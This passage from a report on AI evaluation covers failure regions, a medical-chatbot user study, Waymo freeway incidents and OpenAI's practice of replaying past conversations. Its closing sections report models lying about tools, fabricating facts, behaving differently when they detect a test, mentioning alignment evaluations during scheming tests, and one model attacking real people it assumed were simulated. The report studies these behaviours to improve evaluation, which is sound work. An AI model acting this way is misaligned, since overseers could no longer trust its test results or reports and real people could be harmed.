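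A failure region can pass a check on new questions and still depend on the test set-up. In the instruction-following test, 48.5% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's answers hit the length limit, and these passed 45 percentage points less often than its other answers. Results on items near this model's apparent boundary may therefore reflect the length limit as much as its ability to follow instructions, as with the long puzzles in CogniLoad.

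In ROBOGATE, Kim trained a robot model called GR00T N1.6 on data from one simulator, where it then succeeded at 97.65% of its tasks. It failed all 68 tasks in ROBOGATE's simulator, and so did six other model entries. When every model fails every task, including the easiest ones, the first thing to check is the set-up. Kim rules out a fault in the connection between the models and the simulator because the scripted controller completed all 68 tasks. But that controller presumably doesn't rely on camera images as these models do, so its success can't rule out a fault in how the models received images or sent commands. The objects, scenes and lighting also differed between the two simulators.

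A failure region is also useful only if someone can recognise it before running the model. An operator can do this when the boundary is defined by friction and mass, which are both measurable, but not when it is defined by estimated difficulty, which nobody knows for a new task until several models have tried it. ProbeLLM's descriptions partly meet this condition. A reader could probably use them to sort new questions by topic, but sorting by type of error would require knowing the error in advance.

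### How common the failures are

The error rates from these searches don't estimate how often a model will fail in use. The Panda succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread runs and 63.9% of the runs near the boundary, and a scripted controller completed all 68 fixed tasks. The results differ because the three sets of tests mix conditions differently. The evenly spread runs aren't typical of a factory either, since Kim chose the ranges and tested light and heavy objects about equally often. Similarly, ProbeLLM's 80% error rate for Llama 3.1 8B applies to questions that the search produced because similar ones had caused failures.

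A map of success rates can still help estimate how often a model will fail in use if the evaluator multiplies the predicted failure rate of each combination by its share of real tasks and adds up the results. The estimate depends heavily on how often the factors occur together. Suppose each of ten factors is in its upper half in 50% of tasks, and a model fails 60% of the time when all ten are. If the factors are independent, only about 0.1% of tasks fall in this region, and the model fails there on about 6 of every 10,000 tasks. But in real tasks the factors are often correlated. If they rise together often enough for 10% of tasks to fall in the region, the model fails there on 600 of every 10,000 tasks.

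## Failures found only in use

An evaluator can weight the success rates measured for different combinations of factors by how often each combination occurs in real tasks, but real use often involves factors that weren't tested. When a system that tested well fails in use, known factors may have interacted, which calls for a better way of combining them, or the failure may come from an untested condition, which calls for adding a factor. In the cases below, the evidence points mostly to untested conditions.

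### Medical chatbots and their users

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student at the cinema gets a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups had to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would, and mostly relied on internet search or their own knowledge. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and ran conversations in which a language model played the patient.

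| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | at most about 48% | about the same as people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies the control group's 48% in the table. The chatbot users therefore did worse than people using their usual methods, but this doesn't show that chatbots were worse than no help.

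On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with users, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

When the model had mentioned a relevant condition, people listed one in at most about half of the conversations. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. People listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Their shorter lists also explain some of the loss, because an answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition.

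Standard tests predicted these failures poorly. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. Across scenarios, MedQA scores were largely unrelated to users' results.

The simulated patients were not much better predictors. They chose a course of action as well as the models alone did, so they did not reproduce real people's difficulty with that choice. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly, whereas real people varied much more. For naming conditions, simulated scores had almost no relationship to human scores for any of the three models. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise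 and a modest relationship is possible, but an evaluator couldn't have used the simulations to find the scenarios where people would struggle.

The study added a human user. Earlier tests had covered the models' medical knowledge, but not whether people could supply the right details and recognise the right suggestion. Naming a medical condition requires all three, so weakness in any one limits the final result, as in a noncompensatory model. The user was a previously untested factor, but the study gives no evidence that this factor compounds with medical difficulty. Showing that would require a larger loss from adding a user in harder scenarios, measured on a stated scale. The models' scores for naming conditions are too close to the maximum to rank the scenarios by difficulty. Their scores for choosing a course of action are further from the maximum, but ten scenarios are very few for such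 a comparison.

The participants were role-playing, and the experiment ran between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. Newer models would probably ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users, and nothing in their data suggests that they will.

### Driverless cars and their stated limits

A medical chatbot accepts almost any question from anyone. Developers of driverless cars, in contrast, specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions within which a car may drive itself, which can include types of road, speeds, areas and weather. Specifying this domain resembles claiming that the failure region lies outside it.

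Engineers look for *triggering conditions* within the domain. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines these as specific conditions in a driving scenario that set off a hazardous reaction even though no part has broken. For example, low sun can hide a traffic light from a camera. Conditions can also act together, so the concept covers combined failures. The standard aims to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

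Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, discovered in use that its cars could mishandle temporary freeway closures. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, in November 2026. Another Waymo car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from November 11 until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California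 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

A freeway coincided with a temporary change to the rules of the road. Waymo's cars had driven on freeways before, and by November the company knew about this combination because its cars had also driven into freeway construction zones in May. Restrictions and corrective measures followed, but they evidently weren't enough. The published accounts don't contain enough information to tell whether this is a case of compounding. That would require knowing how often the cars wrongly enter closures on freeways and on city streets, and how often they make comparable mistakes on each type of road when there is no closure.

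Most freeway driving involves no closure, so the ban excludes a lot of safe driving along with the dangerous combination. But restricting the domain by road type sets a boundary that everyone can recognise, because an operator can tell in advance whether a route uses a freeway, while a closure may appear without notice.

Waymo's own analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The November incidents are consistent with this, because a car that drives into a closure without hurting anyone doesn't count as an injury crash, and an average over all miles barely reflects rare conditions. If the cars drove 0.1% of their miles near freeway closures and crashed ten times as often there as elsewhere, their overall crash rate would rise by less than 1%.

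### Failures without a count of successes

Reports of the Waymo incidents don't include the number of freeway closures the cars had handled correctly. Most incident records have this gap, because people report failures but rarely report uneventful uses. Without a count of those uses, nobody can calculate a failure rate or tell whether two factors compound.

Suppose a database contains 65 reports of a chatbot misreading a contract, and 40 of them concern contracts that are both long and cluttered. The table shows the failure rates under two assumptions about use. In the first, people gave the chatbot 1,000 contracts of each type. In the second, they gave it 4,000 long, cluttered contracts and 1,000 of each other type.

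| Contract | Reported failures | Rate with equal use | Rate with more long, cluttered contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, clean | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Long, clean | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Short, cluttered | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Long, cluttered | 40 | 4% | 1% |

The failure rate for long, cluttered contracts would be 1.5% if the separate effects of length and clutter added in percentage points, and about 2% if they added in logits. With equal use, the rate is higher than both figures, so the combination is super-additive on both scales. With the other pattern of use, the same 65 reports show that the combination does less harm than the separate effects imply.

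Knowing how often people used the system isn't enough to estimate how often it fails, because people don't report every failure. Dramatic failures attract attention, but someone who follows poor medical advice and recovers may never learn that it was poor. If errors are hardest to notice in long, cluttered contracts, users will miss more of them there, and any compounding of length and clutter won't show up in the database. Incident reports are good for discovering that a type of failure exists, but estimating how often it happens requires a sample of ordinary use that includes successes.

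### Replaying past conversations

Companies that run chatbots have such a sample in their logs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses past conversations to test a model that it hasn't yet released:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying information removed.
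2. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Have another model check the responses for known types of misbehaviour, and use the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same checks to real conversations and compare.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 types of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates, although they revised the forecasts after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models.

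Forecasts made by replaying conversations were better at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the usual tests 7 times.

Forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates. But some types of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a forecast of no change will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and 0.87 for a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2, the previous model in the comparison.

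By the team's planned measure of error, the replay was no better overall than assuming no change. It came closer for 8 of the 11 types of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. An evaluator doesn't know in advance which rates will change. Four examples show how uneven the results were, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
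|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that the model and the users' requests matched real use. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay system and the real one, such as how the tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The miss was another case of an untested condition, because the replay used real conversations but not the released model's tool setup.

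Tools matter even more for coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses. Another model was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model had access to the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

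Replaying past conversations can miss failures caused by a combination of difficulty factors. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of one million, unless evaluators deliberately oversample risky conversations and correct for it. Past conversations also reflect what people asked of an older model. If users give a more capable model longer and harder tasks, the replay will contain too few of the combinations most likely to cause failures.

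The third limit is that the replay stops after one response. It would include the incomplete descriptions of symptoms that Bean and colleagues observed, because real users wrote the messages. But it can't show whether a user would add the missing details when asked, or pick out the right suggestion. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but they were forecasting misbehaviour in the model's responses, not how users acted on them.

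OpenAI's forecasts cover types of misbehaviour rather than reasoning errors sorted by difficulty, but the same logs could be used to study both. Rating a sample of conversations for length, depth and irrelevant text would show how often these factors rise together in real use. Grading the new model's responses would then give a failure rate for each combination. Grading is the hard part because users' questions don't come with correct answers.

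Outside researchers can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data.

### When a model recognises the test

Laboratory tests also differ from use because the model may detect that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each record of its own work came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from replayed ones. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

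The model also sometimes mentioned, without being asked, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Williams and colleagues found such mentions in its written reasoning in 26.8% of tests for scheming (secretly working against the developers' aims), compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These figures don't measure how often the model changed its behaviour.

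Experiments on behaviour give mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The author calls these results very tentative, and the large effect comes from one task.

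OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction when they studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). All six models handled these worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what it measured shifted their scores substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. A model that guesses a test's purpose wrongly can therefore look less safe than it is, so evaluators can't correct for models recognizing tests by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

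Models can also mistake real situations for tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the cybersecurity test it was taking. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

All this evidence concerns safety and honesty and may not apply to maps of reasoning failures. GPT-5.2 never mentioned being in an alignment evaluation during the mathematics and programming tests that Williams and colleagues examined. But a puzzle about people's socks and gloves is obviously a test, unlike most questions an office worker asks about a long contract. An experimenter could write the same reasoning problem as a puzzle and as an office question, then vary its length and depth in each form.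 If the form changed the effect of length or depth, a map based on puzzles would be wrong for contract questions, even with every listed factor at the same level.
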